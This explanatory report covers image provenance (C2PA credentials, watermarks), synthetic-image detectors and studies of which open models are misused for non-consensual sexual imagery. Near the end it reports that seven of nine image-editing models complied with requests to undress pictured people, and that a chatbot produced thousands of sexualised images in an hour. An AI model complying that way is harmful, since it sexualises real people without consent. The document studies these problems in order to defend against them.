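The reader sees a small "cr" mark on the photograph. C2PA recommends that the mark also show which of three grades the manifest received. A well-formed manifest is correctly built, a valid one has passed the checks for tampering, and a trusted one comes from a signer whose certificate traces back to the trust list. Opening the mark shows who signed the manifest and the steps the photograph went through from the camera onwards.

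A stranger downloads the photograph and uses an editor at home to add looters to the flooded street. The new file will probably have no manifest at all. If he copies the original manifest into it, the manifest's hash will not match the altered image. If he signs the forgery with his own key, the validator will find no trusted certificate.

The IPTC has published a real example, a video from its April summit in Toronto. The crew recorded it on a Sony camera and edited it in Adobe Premiere, adding a clip from Adobe's AI generator, Firefly, that carried its own credential. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada signed the result as publisher. Anyone can inspect the chain, including the step that used AI, in the IPTC's public validator.

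### What a valid credential proves

A valid and trusted credential shows which product signed the picture, what the record contained at signing, and that neither the picture nor the record has changed since. It may also name a publisher. It cannot show that the scene is real, because people can stage an event in front of a signing camera or use one to photograph a screen. A newspaper can also print a genuine picture under a false caption. C2PA says its specification should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

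That trust depends partly on how well the signer guards its key. An AI company that generates and signs a picture in its own data centre controls the whole process, so its statement of the picture's origin is very reliable. A camera is in its owner's hands, often offline, and the owner may be the person who wants to cheat. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot support high-confidence results, and they want manufacturers to keep keys and signing in a secure enclave, a walled-off part of the chip. This is a problem for the case for provenance, because the camera photograph is supporters' main answer to the unknown model, yet it is less secure than the label on a cooperative company's synthetic picture. If someone steals a key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft.

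An accurate record can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph and makes a trivial change with an AI tool, which truthfully records that AI modified the picture. If a platform shortens that record to the label "AI", the label discredits a real event. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of the image changed, with a thumbnail of the original.

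Supporters are less united about pictures with no credential. Asked whether people should distrust them, C2PA answers "Maybe", and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. The IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. Which position is right depends on how many genuine pictures have credentials. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures are forged and that no forgery has a trusted credential. If 2% of the genuine pictures are signed, 982 pictures have no credential and about 10% of those are forged, so a missing credential is almost no evidence of forgery. If 90% of the genuine pictures are signed, only 190 have no credential, and 53% of those are forged. A missing credential would then count against forgeries from any model, known or unknown, but it would also cast suspicion on 90 genuine pictures.

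### Recovering a lost record

Credentials are often lost by accident, because many social networks discard the embedded manifest when they make smaller copies of uploaded pictures. Anyone can also delete the manifest deliberately, and C2PA acknowledges that its standard does not protect against complete removal. The IPTC defends this as a design choice, because many tools have legitimate reasons to strip such data.

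The standard lets a validator recover a manifest that has been lost from the file. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark. The validator reads the identifier and looks up the copy.

A textbook scheme shows how a watermark too faint to see can still be read. The operator keeps a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel of a one-megapixel picture. An encoder adds this pattern to the brightness values, changing each by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. To read the watermark, a decoder subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each remaining value by the pattern's value at that pixel, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 around the average, the total will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. In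 a marked picture each pixel adds an extra 1, which raises the total by 1,000,000. Even if compression destroyed three quarters of the signal, the remaining 250,000 would be five times the ordinary fluctuation. An encoder can write an identifier by using a separate pattern for each binary digit.

Watermarking is easier than protective perturbation because the watermark only has to be readable by a decoder that its designers control.

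SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, also hides a signal in the pixels for a matching detector to find, but its method is more elaborate than the textbook one. OpenAI now uses it alongside C2PA. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company uses both because a manifest holds much more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or a change of file format. However, Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost completely with little damage to the picture. They also warn against giving the public unlimited use of a detector without further safeguards, since an attacker could use its results to learn how to defeat the watermark.

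A watermark can lead a validator to a picture's stored manifest, but the hash must also match to prove that the picture is unchanged. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. (A fingerprint is a rough summary computed from the picture, which a validator can match against a database.) Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the picture matched the hash in a manifest, either a valid one in the file or a stored one found through the watermark. So if a platform has deleted the manifest but left the picture data alone, the watermark fully restores the proof. If the platform has also resized the picture, the validator can find the record but cannot prove that nothing else changed. The reader could still compare the picture with the stored thumbnail, which would expose added looters but perhaps not a small retouch. Fingerprints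 give only near matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review them.

### Who uses it in late 2026

The IPTC's list of July 2026 and OpenAI's own pages give a fair picture of what people can use now.

| Stage | Products in use |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Sony sells still cameras and a camcorder that sign; Canon offers signing on two models for news organisations; Leica and Nikon models use older versions of the standard |
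| Phones | Google's Pixel phones support credentials; Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds them to pictures edited with AI |
| Editing | Adobe's Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere |
| Generators | OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft add credentials to AI-generated content |
| Platforms | LinkedIn displays credentials; TikTok reads them to label AI-generated uploads; YouTube uses them to mark footage from a camera |
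| Public checking | OpenAI's tool looks for OpenAI's own signals in images, audio and PDFs; the IPTC's tool reads credentials and checks for verified publishers |

In May this year, OpenAI passed C2PA's conformance programme, added SynthID to its images and opened a preview of its checking tool. In July it extended the watermark to audio and let other companies build the check into their own software. OpenAI's *Content provenance* includes a sample validator result, which lists a trusted C2PA manifest with OpenAI as the issuer, the model's name and the time of generation, and separately reports that SynthID was not detected. If neither signal is found, the public tool draws no conclusion, because the signals may have been lost. The tool also does not recognise images from other companies' generators, and a model on a misuser's own computer may add no signal at all.

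In February C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. That figure counts organisations, and is weak evidence of how many of the pictures people see have a credential. Young and colleagues expect that, for now, a check on most files will find nothing. Laws may change this. They report that California will require makers of cameras and phones sold there to offer provenance data on devices produced from 2028, although owners may leave it off.

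### A broadcaster in wartime

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has had to defend its reporting against large amounts of false material since Russia's invasion. Kyrylo Lesin of Suspilne said in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* that the broadcaster regarded C2PA as crucial for helping audiences tell trustworthy content from other sources.

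Suspilne Ukraine has since launched a trial version for photographs on its website, with audio and video to follow. A grant from BBC Media Action paid for two professional cameras that sign their pictures and for services to transfer the pictures securely. A certification authority provided free certificates, one kind for the record of origin and edits and another to identify Suspilne as publisher. Readers open the "cr" mark to see where a photograph came from. With only two such cameras to cover the war, the chain will presumably begin in the newsroom for many pictures, where staff vouch for a file that someone sent them. The signature then proves that Suspilne published the picture and that nobody has altered it since. This is enough to expose a doctored copy that uses the broadcaster's name, but journalists still have to check the original.

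The Ukrainian case came up again at the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reported that people once expected such signatures to help expose fakes, but that the task is now to sign what is genuine. This is harder for television than for a website. A full chain would run from the lens to the viewer's screen, but specialised news-editing software and some of the cameras that supply footage do not support the standard. Video servers, encoders and the broadcast signal would also have to preserve the record. France Télévisions has started more simply, by signing its daily news programme as a single finished file.

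### The danger to journalists and activists

A record of who made a picture, where and with what device can endanger the person who made it. The human rights group WITNESS supports provenance in principle, but its July report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, examines how others could abuse it, using scenarios involving journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. In one, which the technology writer Masnick quotes at length, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She then films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip to a press freedom organisation, intending to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

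Somebody could map an activist's movements by combining the times, places and device details in their published photographs, even if the files omit the activist's name and no single one reveals much. WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry a credential, which the standard would allow without modification. Readers may also leave a trace when they check a picture.

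C2PA anticipated some of this, and WITNESS took part in its assessment of possible harms. The standard is voluntary and records who a person is only through an optional identity extension. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the 2025 version of the specification, strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain data is included. When someone edits a picture into a new version, the editing program can also redact assertions from the old manifest, such as the location. It must record the redaction and the kind of information removed, and it must not remove the list of actions or the hash. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence, deletes the details of the person who filmed it and still has a verifiable file to offer a court.

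These provisions help people who know that the information is there. The filmmaker did not know, and "strongly encourages" does not oblige her software's maker to ask before adding her name. Redaction also happens after the first file exists, so it cannot protect someone whose original is intercepted or seized. It might not remove the details from a copy of the manifest in an online repository either. C2PA leaves privacy there to each repository's operator, so a watermark meant to recover lost records might lead back to details that somebody had tried to remove. Software makers could prevent the filmmaker's accident by leaving identity off until the user turns it on, but neither a default setting nor the technical standard can stop a government from making identity compulsory.

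An activist can always decline to sign, or strip the record before publishing. How much this hurts the video's credibility depends on how widely everyone else signs. While credentials are rare, an unsigned video of police violence looks like any other video. If provenance succeeds as the IPTC hopes, viewers will come to expect credentials, and the police could point to their absence.

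## The case for detecting synthetic pictures

A forensic detector is a classifier that judges from the picture alone whether it is synthetic. It can examine pictures that nobody has signed, marked or altered in advance, which probably include most of those on an anonymous message board. The woman whose holiday photograph a stranger edited did not need to prepare it, and the detector does not rely on a watermark, which the model's developer might not add and the stranger might remove. The people behind such a board are unlikely to run a detector, but a social network, a newspaper or the woman herself can check any copy they find.

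Supporters also like that a detector, unlike a perturbation, can be updated after a picture is published. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fleet* that researchers have relied too much on finding a permanent feature of synthetic pictures, and should build detectors that adapt quickly to each new model. Other researchers still look for traces that carry over to unseen generators, meaning those whose pictures were not in the detector's training data. The field has reason to pursue both approaches, because a detector that already catches some of a new model's pictures needs less updating.

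### Traces of enlarging

Almost every image generator works on a compact representation and enlarges it into a full picture. Suppose a network doubles the length of a row of three brightness values, 10, 20 and 40, by copying each one. The result is 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, and the differences between neighbours are 0, 10, 0, 20, 0. Every second difference is zero, a pattern that a photograph would not have. Real generators pass learned filters over the enlarged values, which weakens the pattern but may not remove it.

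A Fourier transform makes such repeating patterns easier to find. It describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, and a pattern that repeats at a fixed distance appears as a peak. According to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), synthetic pictures typically have peaks at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes an early detector developed for pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. The detector was a classifier trained on a single curve, computed from the transform, that showed the strength of broad and fine waves.

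These traces might carry over to a model that comes out next year, because it will probably have to enlarge something too. But its developer can choose a different enlarging method. *EviDet* (2026) notes that a well-known detector that compares pixels in 2-by-2 blocks gets worse when generators change their enlarging method or do more refining afterwards. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that recent models have suppressed much of the regular pattern that made early GANs detectable. The early detector's developers even proposed a training penalty that would teach generators to match the wave pattern of real pictures.

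*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) looks for a trace with a more general cause. In real pictures, finer waves are weaker, but in many synthetic ones the strength rises again at the finest end. The paper links this rise to the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers, and reports it in several kinds of model, including some that do not use the enlarging method earlier researchers thought was the cause. If the explanation is right, a developer could not remove the trace just by changing the enlarging method.

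### Rebuilding the picture

A latent diffusion model's encoder and decoder form an autoencoder. The latent holds far fewer numbers than the picture, so the decoder can produce only a small fraction of all possible pictures. Every picture the model generates is in that fraction, but photographs almost never are. A reconstruction test passes a picture through the autoencoder and measures how much it changes.

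If a decoder could only output brightness values in multiples of 8, it would reproduce a generated pixel of 48 exactly but turn a photographed pixel of 51 into 48, an error of 3. Real decoders have far subtler limits, but the error helps identify generated pictures in the same way. *AEROBLADE* (2024) applies this test without any training. It rebuilds the picture with the autoencoders of several known models and takes the smallest error, assuming that the autoencoder of the model that made the picture will give the best match.

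A blurred photograph also rebuilds well, because it has little fine detail to lose. When Pandey (2026) tested the method on slightly blurred real photographs in *Déjà VAE*, it flagged 48% of them as synthetic. Comparing each picture with its copy using the middle layers of DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained on general pictures, reduced this to 5.5%.

Pandey then asked whether the trace is common to latent diffusion or specific to one decoder. The study copied 200 pictures from each generator with eight autoencoders and set the threshold to flag 5% of matching real photographs.

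| Generator | Caught with its own decoder | Caught with a near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99% | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95% | 16% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7% |

The SDXL row compares two releases of one autoencoder whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey first tried the wrong release, saw the prediction fail and then found the matching release, so this result is a weaker test than the other two. The pattern is still the same in all three rows.

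The test therefore works very well on some unknown models and poorly on others. A LoRA normally changes only the denoiser, so pictures from thousands of private add-ons to Stable Diffusion still pass through a decoder that the defender can download. The test could completely miss pictures from a base model with a new decoder until somebody adds that decoder to the test.

### Borrowing a pretrained vision model

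Both of these families rely on faint physical traces, which compression and resizing can weaken. Another approach starts with a large general-purpose vision model, trained on an enormous variety of images, that turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. The detector's makers freeze this model and train only a small classifier on its features.

In *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why detection might work. For each of 1,000 subjects, such as a kind of bird or vehicle, they averaged a model's features for the real pictures and for the synthetic ones. The two averages were further apart than chance would explain, and the direction from real to synthetic was similar across subjects, so a shift learned from cars should help with birds. They built a detector around this shared direction,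 with small corrections for different kinds of content.

That analysis used synthetic pictures only from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it directly explains why the detector works on unfamiliar subjects but not why it works on unfamiliar generators. The finished detector did transfer well to other generators in their tests, perhaps because the frozen model represents something that many generators get slightly wrong.

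Researchers disagree about how far to retrain the large model. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* that unrestricted retraining makes it memorise the fingerprints of particular generators, which soon become obsolete. They train a LoRA briefly and decide when to stop by testing the detector on pictures from a separate source. They also add a language model that explains the verdict, since moderators and journalists need more than a score. The verdict is fixed before the language model starts, so the language model cannot make detection worse, but it will also justify a wrong verdict.

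### Pairs that differ only in the traces

Whatever its design, a detector learns any difference that separates the real and synthetic pictures in its training set. If all the real ones show dogs and all the synthetic ones show cats, it will learn to recognise cats. Less obvious differences also mislead detectors. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, studied a strong detector whose synthetic training pictures were all 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the real ones were larger. Only real photographs showed signs of shrinking during training, so the detector took shrinking as evidence that a picture was real and classified shrunken synthetic pictures as real.

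Rajan and colleagues made each synthetic training picture from a real photograph by sending it through the autoencoder once, with no denoising. The copy has the same subject, size and colours as the original, and differs almost only in the traces that the decoder leaves. This takes about a tenth of the computation needed to generate pictures in the usual way. With 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic training pictures, their detector caught 83% of fakes at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 47% for the usual method.

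A detector trained only on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, paired with copies of those patterns, caught unprocessed synthetic photographs nearly as often as a detector trained on real photographs. But it also wrongly flagged about 15% of real photographs, so the subject of the training pictures still matters for avoiding false positives.

Matching real and synthetic training pictures is easy to get wrong. Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, trained one detector on JPEG photographs and uncompressed synthetic copies, and it learned to treat compression as a sign that a picture was real. It flagged every uncompressed synthetic picture but only 21% of the compressed ones, and it also flagged 73% of uncompressed photographs. Pandey guards against a related error by adding blurred photographs, labelled as real, to the training pairs. Without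 them, one version of the detector flagged 40% of blurred photographs instead of 4%.

A detector trained on copies from one autoencoder also learns only that kind of trace. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a second set of copies by shrinking each photograph and restoring it with a GAN. A detector trained on the autoencoder copies was better at detecting images from diffusion models, and one trained on the restored copies was better at detecting images from GANs. A single detector trained on both sets was a disappointing compromise, because adjustments that improved performance on one set often did nothing for performance on the other or harmed it. The researchers therefore trained two detectors separately, then trained a third component to combine their evidence.

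### Training on thousands of generators

Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, addressed unknown models more directly by collecting as many known ones as they could. Their program went through a public model-sharing site in order of downloads and generated about 400 pictures with each of 4,763 models, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion. They added 19 models of other designs by hand, as well as commercial services and other models for testing. The collection has 2.7 million synthetic pictures from 4,803 generators, compared with 140 generators in the largest earlier collection.

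One experiment varied the number of models used to produce the training pictures from 3 to 3,333 but kept the total at 100,000 pictures, to separate the effect of more models from that of more pictures. Detection improved as the number of models rose and levelled off after about 1,000. With more models, the detectors also got better at detecting pictures from GANs and from diffusion models that work directly on pixels, although all the training models were latent diffusion models. In a separate comparison, detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen models beat those trained on the 10 most popular ones, regardless of the number of pictures.

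Park and Owens suggest that variants help so much, even when they share a decoder, because each one contributes its own mix of subjects, processing and small design changes. Seeing the same decoder traces across a thousand styles may also make a detector less likely to rely on any one style.

Because generators share traces, a collection can also contain near-duplicates. For each source of subjects, *SSAFE* (2026) grouped generators by the similarity of their pictures, measured with a pretrained vision model, and kept one or a few from each group. For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, it kept Stable Diffusion 1.4 and dropped version 1.5 and Wukong, which use the same decoder. It kept version 1.5 for another source. Cuts like these reduced the training set from 50,000 pictures to 10,000.

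Training a detector on more generators does not always improve it. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) describes a detector that got better at detecting GAN pictures but much worse at detecting those from diffusion models as its makers added more kinds of GAN to the training data. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, found that a few extra generators improve a detector, but that many very different ones spread the synthetic pictures so widely in its feature space that they overlap with real photographs. The overlap was worse when the large vision model stayed frozen. Park and Owens retrained theirs fully, which may be why its performance levelled off but did not decline. Qin and colleagues propose describing every picture as a mixture of a few typical patterns, learned from one GAN, one latent diffusion model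 and one commercial service.

Park and Owens do not want anyone to use detectors trained on their collection directly on pictures in circulation, because they consider the error rates still too high for many critical uses, such as deciding whether to accuse an artist of faking a picture.

### Updating a detector

Training an existing detector only on a new model's pictures can make it much worse at recognising pictures from earlier generators, because the training changes the weights it relied on. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. An update method has to teach the detector to recognise the new model's pictures without this loss, preferably from very few examples.

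Wang and colleagues divide the detector's features into eight groups and train some to respond to real pictures and others to synthetic ones. Pictures from a new generator often trigger the groups meant for real pictures, so the researchers update the detector with a few examples to steer such pictures towards the synthetic groups. They also retrain it on 1,000 stored older pictures so that it doesn't forget what it learned before. Updating with ten examples from the commercial generator Seedream 4.0 raised detection of its pictures from 20.4% to 73.1%.

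After updates for five new generators in a row, one detector's accuracy on the original data fell only from 99.98% to 99.78%. The updates do slightly increase false alarms. Averaged over 64 generators, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine pictures after an update with one example and 3% after an update with ten. The method covers only fully generated pictures, so it is unproven on edited photographs.

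Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) say in *SAIDO* that storing old pictures is often impractical, and their method avoids it. The method splits the new gradient, here the direction in which training would change the weights, into a part along the gradient from earlier training and a part at right angles to it. If the new gradient is (3, 4) and the old one points along (1, 0), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Weights that matter for recognising real pictures mostly follow the first part, because real pictures change little. Weights that matter for synthetic pictures mostly follow the second, so they can learn new traces with less damage to old ones.

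After learning nine generators in sequence, the detector averaged 95.6% accuracy across all of them, compared with 89.6% for ordinary LoRA training. Its accuracy on earlier generators fell by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 for ordinary LoRA training.

### The days after a release

People who maintain a detector can download a new open-weight model, which they cannot do with a commercial service's model. They would probably start by generating a few hundred pictures with it and running the current detector on them. If the model's developer reused a familiar decoder, the detector may already work.

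If defenders need to train a detector for a new model, they can use the model's decoder to turn thousands of ordinary photographs into matched copies without writing prompts. They also need full generations at different sizes and levels of compression, because people will post pictures in those forms. Park and Owens could automate the generation for models that used a common software library, but had to handle others by hand.

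Retraining a small classifier or a LoRA is quick, and most of the remaining work is checking the new version. The maintainers have to test it on pictures from older generators, in case it no longer detects them, and reset the threshold above which it flags a picture. Pandey sets the threshold using only real photographs. For a false positive rate of 5%, it is the score that 50 out of 1,000 photographs exceed. Then every platform that uses the detector has to install the new version.

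Until the detector is updated, forgeries get through. Suppose people post 1,000 forgeries a day from the new model and the update takes ten days. If the old detector catches 20% of them and the updated one catches 73%, the old detector misses 8,000 forgeries in that time. If the platform has kept the pictures and scans them again after the update, it finds another 5,300, but some will have been public for more than a week. A forger could also have used the old detector's result as evidence that a picture was real.

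The gap can last much longer if a base model's maker never publishes it. Nobody can collect samples until the model's pictures circulate and someone shows that they are synthetic. Ten such pictures might then be enough for a first update to a detector.

### Naming the model

Some of the traces that reveal a picture is synthetic can also help identify which model made it, a task called attribution. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* found a distinct pattern of peaks for each generator it examined. Pandey assigned each picture to the autoencoder that changed it least, and for four versions of Stable Diffusion this identified the right decoder between 94.5% and 100% of the time. Attribution could help the maintainers of a detector decide which models to collect next, or help an investigator judge whether a picture is consistent with software on a suspect's computer.

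A method that always picks the closest known model will pick a wrong one when the true model is missing from its list. Pandey found that pictures from Midjourney 5, a commercial generator whose design is secret, looked much like the output of a Stable Diffusion decoder, but drew no conclusion about what Midjourney uses. Even a correct match identifies only the decoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a LoRA trained on one woman's face use the same decoder, so a match could not show which of them made a picture or who used it.

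## How many models does misuse depend on?

A defender who cannot know which model a misuser will pick may still be able to narrow the possibilities. If most forgeries come from a few base models and their variants, the owner of a photograph can compute a perturbation against an ensemble of those base models, a watermark trained into their weights would reach most forgeries, and detector makers know what to train on. All three defences become much harder if misusers draw on hundreds of unrelated models. Some published counts of misused models are in the tens of thousands and others are in single figures, because the large counts are of variants and the small ones are of base models.

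### Tens of thousands of variants

The figure of 35,000 variants that Mai and colleagues cite probably comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). They collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing variants of image models, from the site's opening in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were LoRAs.

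Uploaders used the tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had a tag for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The finding that 96% of such models target women comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger general host, for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, and dropped those that few people had downloaded. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person, 2,008 of them women.

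These figures measure the supply of models, and nobody knows what people made with the files after downloading them. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the 34,439 models "sexy" and fewer than 1% with anything more explicit, but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on all the images and models they could find on Civitai over nearly the same period, 40.6 million images and 231,252 models in total. The site had marked 33,804 of the add-ons as depicting a real person, close to the other count. Merging duplicates and removing fictional characters left 16,078 named individuals. They also report that the share of images the site rated unsuitable for general viewing rose from 41%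 in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This share is a poor measure of abuse, because the rating includes revealing clothing and violence, most of the images need not show real people, and automatic classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men.

### A few base models underneath

Only 9,948 of the 231,252 models could produce a picture on their own. The rest were add-ons such as LoRAs. Wagner and Cetinic looked at the ten most downloaded standalone models and found that most descended from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. They did not trace the ancestry of the other standalone models, so their data do not show how many base models are in use.

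One reason to expect misuse to concentrate on a few models is that an add-on trained for one base model generally won't work on an unrelated one. Each new add-on therefore makes its base model more useful and gives the next person a reason to choose it.

Kamachee and colleagues directly measured how concentrated misuse is among open video models. In October 2025 they listed every general-purpose open video model on Hugging Face from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the past month. These models belonged to ten families, where a family is all the versions and variants of one developer's named model. They then searched for each family by name in three discussion groups for sexual AI content, among the model variants on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai, and among the videos on Civitai.

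Such shares can be turned into one figure, the effective number of families:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²),

where pᵢ is the share of family i. If five families had a fifth each, N would be 5. If one family had everything, N would be 1.

| Family | Hits in sexual discussion groups | Sexual variants | Sexual videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% | 62% | 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% | 8% | no figure |
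| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| The other seven | 8% | 14% | 1% |
| Effective number of families | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

By all of these measures, sexual video from open-weight models depended on one to three families. The last column probably exaggerates the concentration, because it has figures for only four of the ten families. Wan also accounted for 91% of the harmless videos on Civitai, so it was the usual choice on that site for both kinds of video. In the discussion groups, Wan accounted for 40% of the hits in the sexual groups and 16% in the ordinary ones.

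Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content in general, because searching for forgeries of real people would have been unethical and, in some places, illegal. They assume that the two are correlated. Their shares also cover only the ten model families on their list, so they leave out misuse by people who animate a still picture from an image generator or use a company's online service. The omission of online services is large. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that found one company's chatbot, whose weights were not public, producing 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour in January 2026.

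A family can also contain more than one target. The Wan family includes a 14-billion-parameter version and a later 5-billion-parameter one. A defence built for one of them may miss the other, as Pandey's reconstruction test did with two near-identical releases of SDXL's decoder.

Misuse seems less concentrated in a few models for still images than for video. Cui and colleagues attributed fewer than half of the fully synthetic pictures on the message board they studied to Stable Diffusion and SDXL.

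### How quickly the favourite changes

A photograph stays online for years, so its owner also needs to know how long today's most popular models will stay popular. The best evidence comes from Flux, whose first version, a diffusion transformer rather than a U-Net, came out in August 2024. The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December.

The set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand contained 1,271 Flux variants depicting identifiable people and 810 Stable Diffusion ones, although Flux had existed for under five months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. Users had downloaded these Flux variants from Civitai 722,000 times and the Stable Diffusion variants 759,000 times. Among the Flux LoRAs uploaded in December 2024, 44% depicted identifiable people. Flux's lead in the number of variants could be smaller than it looks,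 because Hawkins and colleagues found variants by searching titles for the base model's name, and people who make Flux variants may be more likely to include it. Even so, a base model with a new design had become a leading tool for depicting identifiable people in less than half a year.

Qwen Image 2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein came out weeks apart. If people adopt either one as fast as they adopted Flux, it could have thousands of face LoRAs by the spring of 2027. The message board shows that people kept using older models after Flux was released, so the list of models likely to be misused is getting longer. A rough reading of these sources suggests that the list contains perhaps three to six families at any one time. A perturbation published today also has to work against families that join the list later.

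Researchers can no longer track this shift in the same way, because Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, ending the best public record of which base models people use to copy faces.

### What people ask of public demos

People can misuse an open-weight model without downloading anything. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million demos, called Spaces, which run a model in the visitor's browser for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of Spaces for the research group AI Forensics, puts the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 2.9 million in July 2026. We can learn almost nothing about image forgery from that total, because it includes language models, speech models and many variants.

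On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked demos in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the result for explicit content before showing it, and none checked the user's instruction or uploaded picture. Reading the code would not reveal a safeguard trained into the model itself, so they also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing demos, giving each a single plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the top nine complied.

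They also set up their own image-editing demos, which always returned an error message instead of an image, and logged what people typed for a week. Of 1,081 requests in 33 languages, a vision-language model classified 73% as sexual. Of these sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor, and 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. In that 83%, 95% of the people pictured were women. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, which fits Cui and colleagues' finding that most targets are no longer celebrities.

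Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, since they did not advertise their demos as tools for undressing people. But the figure may be too high, because they deliberately logged no information about users, so one person who got an error message and tried ten wordings counts ten times. Someone who wanted to remove a background would probably have gone to another demo after one error, while a person whose request other tools had refused might have kept trying. They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, and they checked the classifier by hand on a subset but published no error rate. The experiment shows that people with abusive requests readily find a general editing demo and use it like a nudification site, but not what share of the hosting site's users they are or which base models most of them end up using.

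These demos are hard to classify as open or closed. The models' weights are public, but the demos run on computers that Hugging Face provides, so the company could filter requests as OpenAI does.

### Filtering at the source

If misuse depends on a few developers and a few hosts, those companies could act against it, and nobody would need to alter the woman's photograph. Kamachee and colleagues take this view. They want developers to remove sexual material from the training data, train the ability to generate it out of the finished model, and test whether fine-tuning restores that ability. Developers could also release in stages, starting with an online service where they can watch for misuse before publishing any weights. Hosts should search for models made for abuse and delete them.

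Kamachee and colleagues' main example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after filtering adult content out of its training images. They used three sexual terms to search Civitai for images and found at least 179,345 for versions 1.x and 128 for versions 2.x. They also counted 37,075 sexual variants of 1.x and 186 of 2.x, a ratio of 199 to 1.

The number of sexual variants fell from 1.x to 2.x mostly because hardly anyone adapted 2.x for any purpose. People made about 75,700 harmless variants of 1.x and only 930 of 2.x, a drop by a factor of 81. For every 100 harmless variants, there were 49 sexual ones in the 1.x group and 20 in the 2.x group, so the part of the drop specific to sexual content is a factor of about two and a half.

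The filter may have made the model unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote forum posts in which users complained that 2.0 was bad at sexual content, celebrities and artists' styles, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it was bad at sexual content. If so, the filter worked as Stability AI intended on that one model, but users kept using version 1.5, which the company could not take back. Wagner and Cetinic found that two years later the most popular standalone models on Civitai were mostly descendants of 1.5 and SDXL. These counts don't show that the filter reduced the total amount of abuse. It might have done so if Stability AI had applied it to the first release, before an unfiltered alternative existed.

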